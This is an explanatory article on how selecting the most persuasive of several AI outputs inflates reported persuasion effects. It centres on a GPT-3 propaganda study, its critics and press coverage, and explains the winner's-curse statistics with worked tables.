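# Best-of-n selection in AI persuasion studies: why keeping the most persuasive outputs raises the average

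## What is being compared when only the most persuasive outputs are kept?

Best-of-n selection means generating n texts with an AI model and keeping the one that scores highest on some criterion. In AI persuasion studies, researchers ask a language model for several persuasive texts on a topic, measure how much each one changes readers' opinions, and compare the most persuasive one with texts that people wrote. Often the human texts were not selected this way. The average score of the selected texts can never be lower than the average of everything the model wrote, so part of any advantage over the human texts may come from the selection rule.

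The main case is an experiment on propaganda articles written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports results both for all of the model's articles and for the best ones. Here, an *output* is one text that a model generates in response to a prompt, the written instruction. The *benchmark* is the set of texts, usually written by humans, with which researchers compare the outputs.

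### How a persuasion experiment works

Much of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit people online, randomly assign them to one of several treatment conditions or a control condition, and then measure their attitudes, beliefs or intentions (Tappin and Hewitt, 2024, *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*). In a persuasion study, the treatment is usually a text to read, while the control group reads nothing or something unrelated.

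In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 messages from 24 language models in an experiment with 25,982 American participants. They randomly assigned each participant one of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college. They then randomly assigned about 75% of participants to an AI-written message, 5% to a human-written one and 20% to a control group that saw no message. For each person in the AI group, they randomly selected a model and then one of the three messages it had written on that issue. All participants then answered four questions about the policy, scored from 0 to 100.

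A message's persuasive effect is the average opinion score of the people who read it minus the average score of the control group. If the control group averages 50 and the people who read the message average 56, its effect is 6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge, which makes the estimate more precise without changing what it means. Across their experiment, a message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points.

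Random assignment lets researchers read that difference as an effect of the text. People who look for an argument against the electoral college probably dislike it already, but assigning texts at random makes the groups alike on average in everything except what they read. Researchers also don't need to ask people whether the text changed their minds, which people are bad at judging. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) likewise measured the effect of chatting with a model about politics as the gap in average opinion between participants who did so and a control group whose members had no persuasive conversation.

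The measure is limited because it records what people tick on a screen, usually minutes after reading. Stafford, in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a review of the GPT-3 study of the same title, calls professed agreement a very superficial measure and suggests that some participants may simply go along with what they have just read. Some of the change lasts: in the conversation experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But effects in a survey may not carry over to daily life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one open conversation inside a survey moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, whereas eight weeks of covert persuasion would have shifted a vote on the policy by about one percentage point, an estimate that could not be distinguished from zero. The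 two treatments also differed in openness, so the setting alone may not explain the gap. These limits mostly affect how much persuasion the numbers represent. They matter less for which of two texts scores higher, because readers of the model's text and readers of the human text answer the same questions under the same conditions.

### One prompt, many outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early in an article can change the rest of it. Users can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same text. In practice it often doesn't, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating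 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers, and the resulting small discrepancies can change the text.

How much the outputs differ depends on the task and on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, worded the request in ten ways, and ran every wording 100 times on every model. Repeating the same prompt on the same model accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ideas' originality and about 34% of the variation in the number of ideas. They warn that a researcher who looks at a single output can mistake chance for a property of the prompt or the model.

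*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), however, presents experiments in which a model's repeated answers to open-ended questions resembled each other closely, even under settings meant to produce variety. A later re-evaluation, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), attributes much of that resemblance to the answers all addressing the same question, though some remains after correcting for this. The dispute matters here because picking the best output would gain nothing if all of a model's outputs were equally persuasive.

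A model's outputs do not seem to be equally persuasive, at least when they are political messages. In the experiment with 24 models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points, compared with 0.98 for differences between models after allowing for their size. Which message a participant saw therefore mattered more than which model had written it. The random draw of tokens does not account for all of the spread between messages, because the three messages on each issue came from slightly different prompts, and some of the smallest models wrote messages that were off topic or incoherent. Messages made by people vary too. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, and found small but meaningful differences in effect that were hard to predict in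 advance.

Researchers have responded by testing more than one output. Goldstein and colleagues had GPT-3 write three articles per topic. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a model wrote a slightly different message for each participant, so that the findings would not depend on the quirks of one text a researcher had picked.

### The true effect and the measured effect

An output's *true effect* is the average change in agreement it would cause across the whole population of readers. Nobody can observe this directly, so a study estimates it with the *measured effect*, the average change among the readers who took part. The difference between the two is *sampling error*, which shrinks as more readers take part.

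Suppose 45% of a population would agree with a claim after reading a certain article. If 100 people from that population read it, the share who agree will differ from 45% by five points or more about one time in three, just because of who was sampled. With 2,500 readers, the share will differ by about one point or more equally often.

Experiments that test many messages have to divide their readers among them. The assignment rules in the 24-model experiment imply roughly 81 readers for each message by GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, the most advanced models tested, and only about 12 for each message by the smallest models. Such small samples matter little when estimating a model's average, because the errors of its 30 messages largely cancel out, but they make it hard to tell which message is best. Tappin and Hewitt distinguish the message with the largest *estimated* effect from the one with the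 *truly* largest effect, and note that small samples can often mislead a campaign choosing between messages. The top-scoring message has usually benefited from luck as well as merit, so its measured effect tends to overstate its true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

### Three outputs and one human text

Suppose a study has so many readers that the measured effects equal the true ones. A model writes three texts on one topic, and 40% of readers agree with the claim after reading the first, 45% after the second and 50% after the third. A person writes one text on the same topic, and 47% of its readers agree.

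| What represents the model | Agreement | Compared with the human text (47%) |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all three outputs | 45% | 2 points behind |
| The best output only | 50% | 3 points ahead |
| The worst output only | 40% | 7 points behind |

A control group would not change the gaps between the texts. If 25% of people agree without reading anything, the model's texts have effects of 15, 20 and 25 points, and the human text has an effect of 22.

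The model loses when all three of its texts are averaged but wins when only the best one counts. The prompt, the texts, the readers and their answers are the same across the rows of the table. Only the choice of which texts to count differs. That choice raises the model's score by 5 points, from 45 to 50, and this increase is called the *selection gain*.

Stafford objects to the best-output comparison in the GPT-3 study on these grounds. Testing several outputs and discarding the weaker ones always raises the average, so Stafford considers the result meaningless. The example suggests a slightly milder verdict, because the text that scored 50 is more persuasive than the human text that scored 47, and somebody who owned both would do better to publish the first. But it doesn't follow that the model writes more persuasively than the person.

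### Filters on form, content and outcome

Researchers discard outputs for different reasons, and only some of these reasons create the problem.

A filter on *form* selects outputs by features such as length. Goldstein and colleagues discarded GPT-3 articles with fewer than 686 characters or more than 1,936, so that the rest were close in length to the other articles in the study. A computer can apply this filter before anyone reads the articles.

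A filter on *content* depends on whether the text contains what it was meant to contain. In the same study, a person read each article and checked whether its title or body made the claim in question. This check requires judgement but no survey answers.

A filter on the *outcome* keeps the texts whose readers agreed most. Goldstein and colleagues also used this filter, for their figure on the best outputs. It is the only one of these filters that uses the data later reported. In this *selection on the outcome*, the same readers' answers determine both which text is kept and its score.

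The filters on form and content can also raise a model's average, sometimes by a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point each for being legible, being on topic and arguing for the right side, and estimated that models averaging 2 or less were entirely unpersuasive. Dropping the failed messages from such a model's set would probably improve its results. But that improvement would be a finding, because the readers' answers could have shown no improvement. Articles that make the required claim might have been no more persuasive than the rest, and a length limit might have removed the strongest text. The outcome filter keeps the top scorer, so it cannot lower the average, whatever the readers answer.

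A content filter keeps this advantage only if whoever applies it hasn't seen the scores, because a checker who knows an article did badly can usually find a reason to say it misses the point.

Researchers can also choose texts for their persuasiveness without using the same data to measure their effect. In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some models generate at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply it predicted would persuade most. The participants whose opinions went into the results had no part in training the second model.

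### The typical output and the best output

The average persuasiveness of all outputs, including the weak ones, shows how persuasive a typical output is. This is the relevant number when nobody checks the texts before they go out, as when someone generates thousands of posts automatically.

The reader may instead want to know how persuasive an output someone could get by picking the best one. This is a reasonable question, since a propagandist or an advertiser can discard weak outputs. The answer depends on the model and on how many outputs there are to choose from, since the best of 300 will usually be more persuasive than the best of three. It also depends on how well the person choosing can tell a strong text from a weak one, and Hewitt's findings on campaign advertisements suggest that this is hard without a test.

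The same two questions arise about people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two groups of laypeople. Ordinary British survey workers moved opinions by 4.7 points. The second group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 such workers in a four-round persuasion tournament, and they moved opinions by 7.2 points. That figure came from new conversations held after the tournament, so it did not reuse the scores that had selected them. The first figure therefore describes typical laypeople, and the second describes laypeople selected for being persuasive. Current AI systems beat the two groups by 8.2 and 5.6 points respectively, so the choice of question changed the size of the AI's lead but not the winner, whereas it does change the winner when texts are as close together as 45, 47 and 50.

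## What did the GPT-3 propaganda study report for its best outputs?

Goldstein and colleagues picked out GPT-3 articles that had scored well. After reading these, 52.7% of people agreed with the claim the articles promoted, compared with 47.4% after reading propaganda from real foreign campaigns. When the researchers counted every article GPT-3 had written from the same prompts, agreement was 46.4%, slightly below the real propaganda.

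The survey tested text from GPT-3 davinci in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the paper appeared in February 2024. Newer models persuade much better, so the study is a poor guide to what AI can do now. It is still useful for understanding selection because it gives results for the same model with and without selection.

### The articles and the survey

Goldstein and colleagues began with six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert, probably state-aligned campaigns from Iran or Russia. They summed up each article's main point in one plain sentence, the *thesis statement*. One was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians rather than terrorists. Another was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Three of the six concerned Syria. Several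 of the statements are false or debatable.

GPT-3 then wrote titled articles on the same topics. The researchers used few-shot prompting, which means putting examples of the desired kind of text into the prompt. Each prompt contained three propaganda articles on unrelated topics, to set the style and structure, and one or two sentences from the original article that made its main point. The researchers kept three outputs per topic, 18 in all, so that no single odd output would decide the result. At this stage they rejected outputs only for their length. They tested whole articles instead of tweets to make the test relatively hard, because language models usually got worse as their texts got longer.

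Stafford reprints one of the drone articles, picked at random, and calls it grammatical but a bit clunky. The headline gives the share of US drone attacks that target civilians as 80%, which makes the article's point obvious. But the casualty figures are inconsistent, with more than ten deaths a day in one sentence, then seven a month and four a week in the next.

For a second set of outputs, Goldstein and colleagues edited the prompts to see what would happen if a fluent English speaker prepared the input. The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, so they corrected the three example articles and replaced the excerpt from the original with their own thesis statement.

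The survey company Lucid recruited US adults to match the population on geography and demographics. After removing people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes, the researchers had 8,221 respondents. Each respondent first rated four of the six thesis statements, chosen at random, without reading anything about them, and these ratings served as the control data. The respondent then read one article on each of the two remaining topics, one about Syria and one about something else, and rated those two statements. Some of the articles were original propaganda and others were written by GPT-3.

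The main measure is the percentage of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with a thesis statement. The averages weight all topics equally and all GPT-3 articles equally. Goldstein and colleagues also scored the answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) and found similar patterns.

### From 43.5% to 52.7%

The paper's text gives six percentages.

| What people read | Filter applied, beyond the length limit | Agreement | Compared with the original propaganda |
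|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic (control) | – | 24.4% | 23.0 points lower |
| Original propaganda | – | 47.4% | – |
| GPT-3, original prompts, all 18 outputs | None | 43.5% | 3.9 points lower |
| GPT-3, original prompts, the 16 outputs that make the thesis | Content | 45.6% | 1.8 points lower |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, all outputs | None | 46.4% | 1.0 point lower |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, best of three on each topic | Outcome | 52.7% | 5.3 points higher |

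The largest difference in the table is between people who read an article and people who read nothing. The original propaganda nearly doubled agreement, and GPT-3's unfiltered articles raised it by 19.1 points. Across GPT-3's unfiltered, edited and selected articles, agreement ranged from 43.5% to 52.7%, a difference of about nine points.

The study first filtered the articles for content and dropped two of the 18 because they did not make the claim in the thesis statement. This raised the average by 2.1 points, so the two must have scored about 19 points below the others on average. That gap is roughly the whole effect of a typical GPT-3 article, which means these two probably persuaded hardly anyone of the thesis.

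One of the three outputs about Syrian oil and two of the three about the border wall did significantly worse than the original propaganda on both measures. Only two articles failed the content check, so at least one of these three passed it, making its point but persuading fewer people than the original. Keeping only the top scorer would have removed that article.

Without the two articles, the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was 1.8 points and no longer statistically significant. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 was then as persuasive as the original. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two were equally persuasive.

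Editing the prompts had a somewhat larger effect. All the outputs from edited prompts reached 46.4%, 2.9 points more than all the outputs from the original prompts, and nobody had to discard an article for its content or score. But editing has a different weakness, because the edited prompt contained the sentence that the survey later asked people about, while the foreign propagandists had written their articles without knowing the question. Goldstein and colleagues recognise the general problem, noting that GPT-3 would have an unfair advantage if they had misread an article's main point and then used the misreading both to prompt GPT-3 and to measure persuasion.

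The researchers checked whether GPT-3 had scored well merely by repeating the thesis in a bad article. They asked respondents whether the articles were trustworthy and well written, among other things, and GPT-3 did at least as well as the originals. This makes that explanation less likely, although the originals set a low bar, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. The check can't measure how much GPT-3 gained from having the exact wording of the question.

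In the last step, Goldstein and colleagues took the three outputs from the edited prompts for each topic, kept the one that had produced the most agreement, and averaged the results across the six topics. This selection raised average agreement from 46.4% to 52.7%, a gain of 6.3 points, which is more than twice what editing the prompts had added. The selected outputs beat the original propaganda by 5.3 points, but without selection, the outputs from the edited prompts were one point behind it.

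Someone who only read the outputs, without knowing the survey results, might have achieved some of the 6.3-point rise. An article that doesn't make the thesis will seldom score highest, so picking the winner also removes most of the articles that a careful reader would have rejected. Another part of the rise is luck, because the six articles were chosen and scored using the same survey answers. The paper doesn't report enough to separate these parts. It gives no percentage for two of the six combinations of prompt and filter: edited-prompt outputs that make the thesis, and the best outputs from the original prompts.

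### Could a propagandist make the same choice?

Goldstein and colleagues present the last two filters as simulations of what they call human–machine teaming, in which people supervise and improve the model's output. A real propagandist might not publish everything GPT-3 wrote. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that propagandists could pick the best outputs themselves or crowdsource the choice.

The first suggestion costs little. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) calculates when having a person review a model's texts costs less than having a person write them. Suppose a reviewer can check α outputs in the time it takes to write one text, and a share *p* of the outputs is usable. The reviewer then gets α × *p* usable texts in that time. Ignoring the small cost of running the model, reviewing is cheaper than writing whenever α × *p* is greater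 than 1. Musser had little evidence on α and assumed a value between 2 and 10. On average across that range and across estimates of propagandists' wages and output, the model starts to save money when about 25% of its outputs are usable.

If "usable" means making the intended point, GPT-3 easily cleared that threshold, since 16 of its 18 articles did. Keeping only one article in three wastes more output, but it still saves labor if a reviewer can judge three articles faster than a person can write one. Musser's estimates are for short social media posts, so they apply only roughly to news articles. Still, on cost alone, a propagandist could afford to discard two of every three articles.

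Before running a survey, a propagandist would have to predict which of three acceptable articles will change the most minds, and the evidence from campaign advertisements suggests that people find such predictions hard. Musser's reviewer only decides whether a text is acceptable, and the content check in the GPT-3 study asked for a similar judgement. A propagandist who chose by reading might do better than picking at random, but the 52.7% comes from articles chosen using the survey results, so it doesn't measure that propagandist's success.

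Crowdsourcing is closer to what the study simulated, because readers' reactions determine which article is selected, but it takes more work. Respondents read two articles each, for a total of 16,442 readings. These covered at least 42 different articles, counting the six originals and three outputs per topic from each kind of prompt, so the average article had fewer than 400 readers. Even with that many readers, a difference of a few points between two articles can be due to chance. An influence operation might pay for such a test before publishing a handful of important articles, but probably not for thousands of routine ones.

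The paper's abstract concludes that propagandists could create convincing content "with limited effort", and its summary for general readers refers to the "minimal effort" of a person fluent in English. Correcting a prompt and skimming 18 short articles for relevance fit that description, but running a survey to find the best of every three articles does not.

### Stafford's objection and the concession

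Stafford praises the study's preregistered analysis plan, shared data and code, and clear reporting, and is 90% sure that repeating the procedure would give the same result. But Stafford doesn't accept the study as evidence that such propaganda persuades people, because the respondents were barely engaged and only professed agreement. Stafford separately objects that the best-output category "smuggles in the answer" in its own definition, and compares this to saying that AI always generates persuasive propaganda except when it doesn't.

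A propagandist could also keep only the best outputs, which partly justifies the selection, because the size of the rise matters to someone planning a campaign and could have been only half a point. But selecting the most persuasive outputs raises the average by definition, so a rise from 46.4% is no evidence that human–machine teaming works. The comparison with the original propaganda is also uneven, because each topic had only one original article, not three to choose from.

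Stafford concedes that Goldstein and colleagues don't make much of the comparison and that "their main claims don't depend on it". Stafford therefore proposes that we agree not to mention it again.

Most of the paper, including its abstract, doesn't depend on the 52.7% figure. The finding that GPT-3 can write highly persuasive propaganda is based on the difference between 43.5% and 24.4%, and the finding that a fluent English speaker can improve it is based on the 46.4% for edited prompts. The abstract's strongest claim is that GPT-3 is "as persuasive as the original propaganda" under certain conditions. The figures of 45.6% and 46.4% are enough to support that, subject to the reservation about significance above.

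They would have had to change the conclusion, where they write that the teaming strategies made GPT-3's articles "as or more persuasive" than those of the foreign campaigns. Only the 52.7% supports "or more", because every other GPT-3 percentage in the text is below the campaigns' 47.4%. The missing figure for edited-prompt articles that make the thesis might also be above 47.4%, since that is only one point higher than the 46.4% for the whole set. But a small lead would probably have been as hard to distinguish from zero as GPT-3's deficits of 1.0 and 1.8 points were.

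The claim is more prominent in the policy brief that Goldstein and colleagues published in September 2024 through Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). One of its key takeaways is that GPT-3 with human–machine teaming, on average, matched the real propaganda or was "even more persuasive". The brief uses a similar phrase in its results and again in its advice to policymakers. It gives no percentage for any teaming strategy, so readers can't see that one scored 52.7% and the others 45.6% and 46.4%.

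The brief's results section mentions picking each topic's most persuasive article out of three "and/or" improving the prompts. The "and/or" obscures the fact that editing the prompts without selecting articles left GPT-3 slightly behind the original propaganda. In the key takeaways, the selection is called "curating GPT-3 output", and the words "on average" are easy to misread as an average over everything the model wrote. The only average above the original propaganda in the paper's text is that of the six selected articles.

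Stafford's concession is therefore true of the abstract but not of the brief, which policymakers are more likely to read than the body of the paper. On a fair reading of the evidence, GPT-3 with some human help was about as persuasive as the original propaganda.

### How others reported the 53%

Goldstein and colleagues use "curation" in two senses, which caused some of the confusion. They first use it for removing articles that miss the point, which produced the 45.6% figure. A few paragraphs later, they use it for picking the best of three, which contributed to the 52.7% figure. A reader who remembers the first meaning can easily apply it to the second figure.

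In Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), a news article about the study, co-author Michael Tomz explains that the team edited the prompts and would "curate the output by discarding articles that failed to make the intended point". The article reports that, with these additional steps, nearly 53% of people agreed with the thesis statements. It does not mention the selection of the most persuasive article on each topic.

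The 53% figure required the survey results, whereas removing irrelevant articles gave 45.6% with the original prompts. A reader would instead conclude that GPT-3 overtook the human propagandists once someone had improved the prompts and removed the irrelevant articles. That would be an impressive result, because the content filter can be applied before any survey and does not inherently favour the most persuasive articles. The line under the headline goes further, calling AI-generated propaganda "more effective than propaganda written by humans", given a bit of prodding.

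VICE's *AI-Generated Propaganda Is Just as Persuasive as the Real Thing* made a different mistake. It correctly linked the 45.6% to the removal of two articles, but then reported that the AI-generated propaganda outperformed the originals after further steps such as correcting grammar and giving GPT-3 the thesis statement. Those steps describe the edited prompts, which scored 46.4%, below the originals' 47.4%. VICE's article also omits the best-of-three selection and credits its effect to prompt editing, which didn't put GPT-3 ahead.

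Not everyone repeated the stronger claim. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Goldstein worked, summarised the study by Goldstein and colleagues using the unselected result, that people who read GPT-3's propaganda were "nearly as persuaded" as those who read the real thing. Goldstein also warned Hanks, the editor of the news site The Debrief, against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI. A later paper, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, cites the study only for the finding that GPT-3 could write persuasive text with limited effort.

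The wider research of the time also showed no general advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, including the GPT-3 study, for which it used the 0-to-100 agreement scale. The average difference between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied considerably between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average describes an earlier generation of models. The GPT-3 study also found that the model and people were roughly equally persuasive before anyone selected the best outputs.

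Later researchers have avoided this ambiguity. *Generative propaganda* compared articles from a Russian-backed website before and after it began using AI tools. The study used only articles about the invasion of Ukraine, to keep the subject matter similar, and selected them at random, so persuasiveness did not affect which articles were tested. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports both the overall result and the favourable cases, so readers can tell whether the model's lead describes its typical performance or its best. GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were not more persuasive in aggregate than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve instances.

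## Why does keeping the best raise the average, and how much of the rise is real?

Choosing the best of three articles on each topic raised agreement in the GPT-3 study from 46.4% to 52.7%. Of that 6.3-point rise, about 5.6 points probably come from real differences between the articles and about 0.7 from luck. This split is a rough estimate based on an assumed number of readers per article and only six topics. Still, luck would account for most of the rise only if each article had fewer than about 90 readers, and the true number was probably closer to 400. Luck can account for nearly all of the rise in studies with fewer readers or more similar texts.

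The simplest way to see what luck does is to start with texts that don't differ at all.

### Equally persuasive outputs

Suppose a model writes three texts on a topic, and each would lead exactly 45% of the population to agree with a claim. If 390 people read each text, the measured percentages will still differ, and might be 43%, 45% and 48%. A researcher who keeps the top scorer will report 48%, although none of the texts is better than the others.

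The *standard error*, or *s*, is the typical size of the sampling error. For a percentage it is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of readers who agree and N is the number of readers. With p at 45% and N at 390, s is 2.5 percentage points. Since N is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many readers.

With two texts, we can calculate how far the top score will exceed the true effect on average. Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2005), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, use the fact that the higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of the two measured effects is right in the long run because positive and negative errors cancel. The distance is never negative, so sampling error produces an average distance above zero even between equally persuasive texts, and the higher score is too high by half that amount on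 average. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average distance is 1.13 standard errors, which makes the higher score 0.56 standard errors too high.

The same reasoning works for three texts. The distance from the lowest score to the highest is half the sum of the three pairwise distances, and it averages 1.69 standard errors. The bell curve is symmetric, so the highest score is on average as far above the true effect as the lowest is below it. The highest score is therefore too high by half that distance on average, or 0.85 standard errors.

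For larger numbers of texts, the calculation starts from the probability that all n scores fall below some value x. If each score has probability F(x) of doing so, and the scores are independent, that probability is F(x) multiplied by itself n times, or F(x)ⁿ. This gives the whole distribution of the top score, and its average follows by integration. The result has a simple form:

expected top score = true effect + c(n) × s

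The multiplier c(n) depends only on the number of texts. Ben-Haim (2019) goes through the derivation in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* and reproduces a table of the values, some of which appear here with two added columns.

| Outputs (n) | c(n) | Average overstatement when s is 2.5 points | Chance that the top score exceeds the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 points | 75% |
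| 3 | 0.85 | 2.1 points | 88% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.9 points | 97% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 points | 99.9% |

The last column shows why the bias is so dependable. The top score falls below the true effect only if every score does. Each score has an even chance of falling below it, so with ten texts this happens about once in a thousand tries. The multiplier grows slowly because each further increase requires a rarer error. Going from ten texts to 30 raises it only from 1.54 to about 2.04.

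The table comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which is about business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen project turns out worse than its estimate on average. Smith and Winkler call this the optimizer's curse and the average shortfall the *expected disappointment*. The winner's curse in a persuasion study is the same quantity, with texts in place of projects.

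The name "winner's curse" is associated with bidding. When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money. Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, agrees that the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse have a similar mathematical structure. Gelman also stresses that the top scorer is still the best bet. It is a mistake, though, to treat its score as a fair estimate of how it will perform.

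Only the size of the overstatement depends on the bell curve. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the overstatement can't be negative on average, whatever the shape of the errors and whether or not the texts differ. The text that scored highest has a measured effect at least as high as that of the truly best text, and its true effect is no higher. Its score is therefore overstated by at least as much as the truly best text's score. Nobody picked the truly best text for its score, so its error averages zero, and the top scorer's error must average zero or more.

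Only errors that differ between texts produce this bias. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share a source of error, as when several plans for an oil field all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. In a persuasion experiment, the texts share a control group. If the people in that group happen to be two points less favorable than the population, every text's effect looks two points too large, but the ranking of the texts stays the same, so the error doesn't change which text is selected. The standard error in the formula should therefore include only the error from each text's own readers.

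### Why more topics don't remove the bias

Researchers usually expect errors to cancel when they average many measurements. Goldstein and colleagues averaged their best outputs over six topics, so a reader might hope that the luck in the six scores would mostly cancel.

Averaging across topics doesn't cancel the errors, because selection has already removed most of the negative ones. On each topic, the researcher keeps a score that is probably too high and drops the ones that are probably too low. The average of six such scores also tends to be too high, and adding more topics only makes the overstatement more predictable.

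If three texts per topic are equally persuasive and each is measured with a standard error of 2.5 points, keeping the highest scorer raises the measured average on a single topic by 2.1 points, give or take 1.2. Averaging over more topics leaves the rise at 2.1 points but narrows the margin to 0.5 with six topics and 0.05 with 600. An ordinary confidence interval would also shrink, so the researcher would become more and more certain of a gain that doesn't exist.

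Rogard and colleagues analyze the same structure with an example from education. One method of teaching mathematics works better in some school districts and another works better in others. A government wants to know what the national average score would be if every district used its better method. Testing both methods in each district, taking the higher result and averaging over the districts gives too high an answer, because the samples within each district are small and the higher result is partly due to luck. The 52.7% comes from the same calculation, with topics in place of districts and articles in place of teaching methods.

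The size of the bias depends on whether the researcher averages the results before or after choosing the best. Suppose a researcher tests three prompts on all six topics, averages each prompt's results and then picks the best prompt. Averaging partly cancels the errors before the choice, so the standard error falls from 2.5 to 2.5/√6, or about 1.0. If the prompts are equally good, the winning prompt's score is about 0.9 points too high. If the researcher instead chooses separately on each topic and then averages, the full bias of 2.1 points remains. Choosing on each topic also has a real advantage, though, because different prompts can produce the best text on different topics.

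### When outputs really differ

Now suppose that the outputs do vary in persuasiveness. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true effects of a model's outputs on one topic, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. Readers are assigned to texts at random, so the sampling errors are independent of the true effects, and their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The measured effects therefore have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²), which is larger than σ.

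If the true effects and the errors are both normal, so are the measured effects. The multiplier c(n) then applies to them just as it applied to pure error:

measured selection gain = c(n) × √(σ² + s²)

To split this gain, one needs the reliability, the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from true differences:

ρ = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Among texts that scored ten points above average, some are very good, some are ordinary texts with lucky samples, and most are a bit of both. If true differences and sampling error have equal variance, ρ is one half, and the true effects of these texts are on average five points above the mean, with luck accounting for the other five. In general, a text's expected true effect is ρ times as far above the mean as its measured effect. ρ is the slope of the line that best predicts true effects from measured ones.

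The rule also holds for winners. Researchers choose texts by measured effect alone, so once a text's score is known, the fact that it won adds no information about its quality. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper on online product tests, proves a closely related result for companies that launch only features whose measured effects exceed a threshold. If the true effects and errors are normally distributed and the company knows the distribution of true effects, estimates shrunk in this way are right on average for the launched features.

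Multiplying the measured gain by ρ gives the real part, and the remainder is the winner's curse:

real part = c(n) × σ² / √(σ² + s²)

winner's curse = c(n) × s² / √(σ² + s²)

The number of outputs affects both lines only through c(n). So if the number of readers per text stays the same, writing more texts raises the real gain and the winner's curse in the same proportion.

The next table applies the formulas to the best of three outputs, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Only the true spread between the outputs changes from row to row.

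| True spread σ | Reliability ρ | Measured gain | Real part | Winner's curse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 0.7 |

As the texts become more different, the measured gain rises and the winner's curse falls, because a clearly better text needs little luck to score highest. When the texts are nearly alike, sampling errors determine which one scores highest. In the second row, the measured gain is barely higher than it would be for identical texts, so a researcher could hardly tell the two cases apart from the gain alone.

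Smith and Winkler studied the same change slightly differently. They placed the best of three alternatives one step above the middle one and the worst one step below it, then simulated how the overstatement changed as the step grew. Their original figures were wrong because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

| Step between alternatives, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best | Overstatement, original figure | Overstatement, corrected |
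|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The overstatement columns are in standard errors. With steps of one standard error, the corrected figure for the bias is more than twice the uncorrected one. The uncorrected figures still appear, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes, and they make the bias seem to disappear much sooner than it does. The bias can persist even when the choice is usually right, because the best alternative is more likely to win when its own error is favorable.

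Evenly spaced alternatives are also an easy case, since no two of them are close. When true effects follow a bell curve, two of the three will often be nearly equal, and which one scores higher will depend on luck. The winner's curse then fades more slowly than in Smith and Winkler's table.

The winner's error can't be larger than the largest of the n errors, which averages c(n) × s. So whatever the true effects are, the winner's curse is at most c(n) × s on average, which is its value when the texts are equally persuasive. With three texts and a standard error of 2.5 points, that limit is 2.1 points.

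### What happens when new readers test the winner

If researchers show the winning text to a fresh sample of readers, its score will usually drop. The new readers' answers weren't used to choose the text, so their errors are as likely to lower its score as to raise it. On average, the new score still includes the real part of the text's gain but not the winner's curse, which is the part that came from favorable errors in the first scores.

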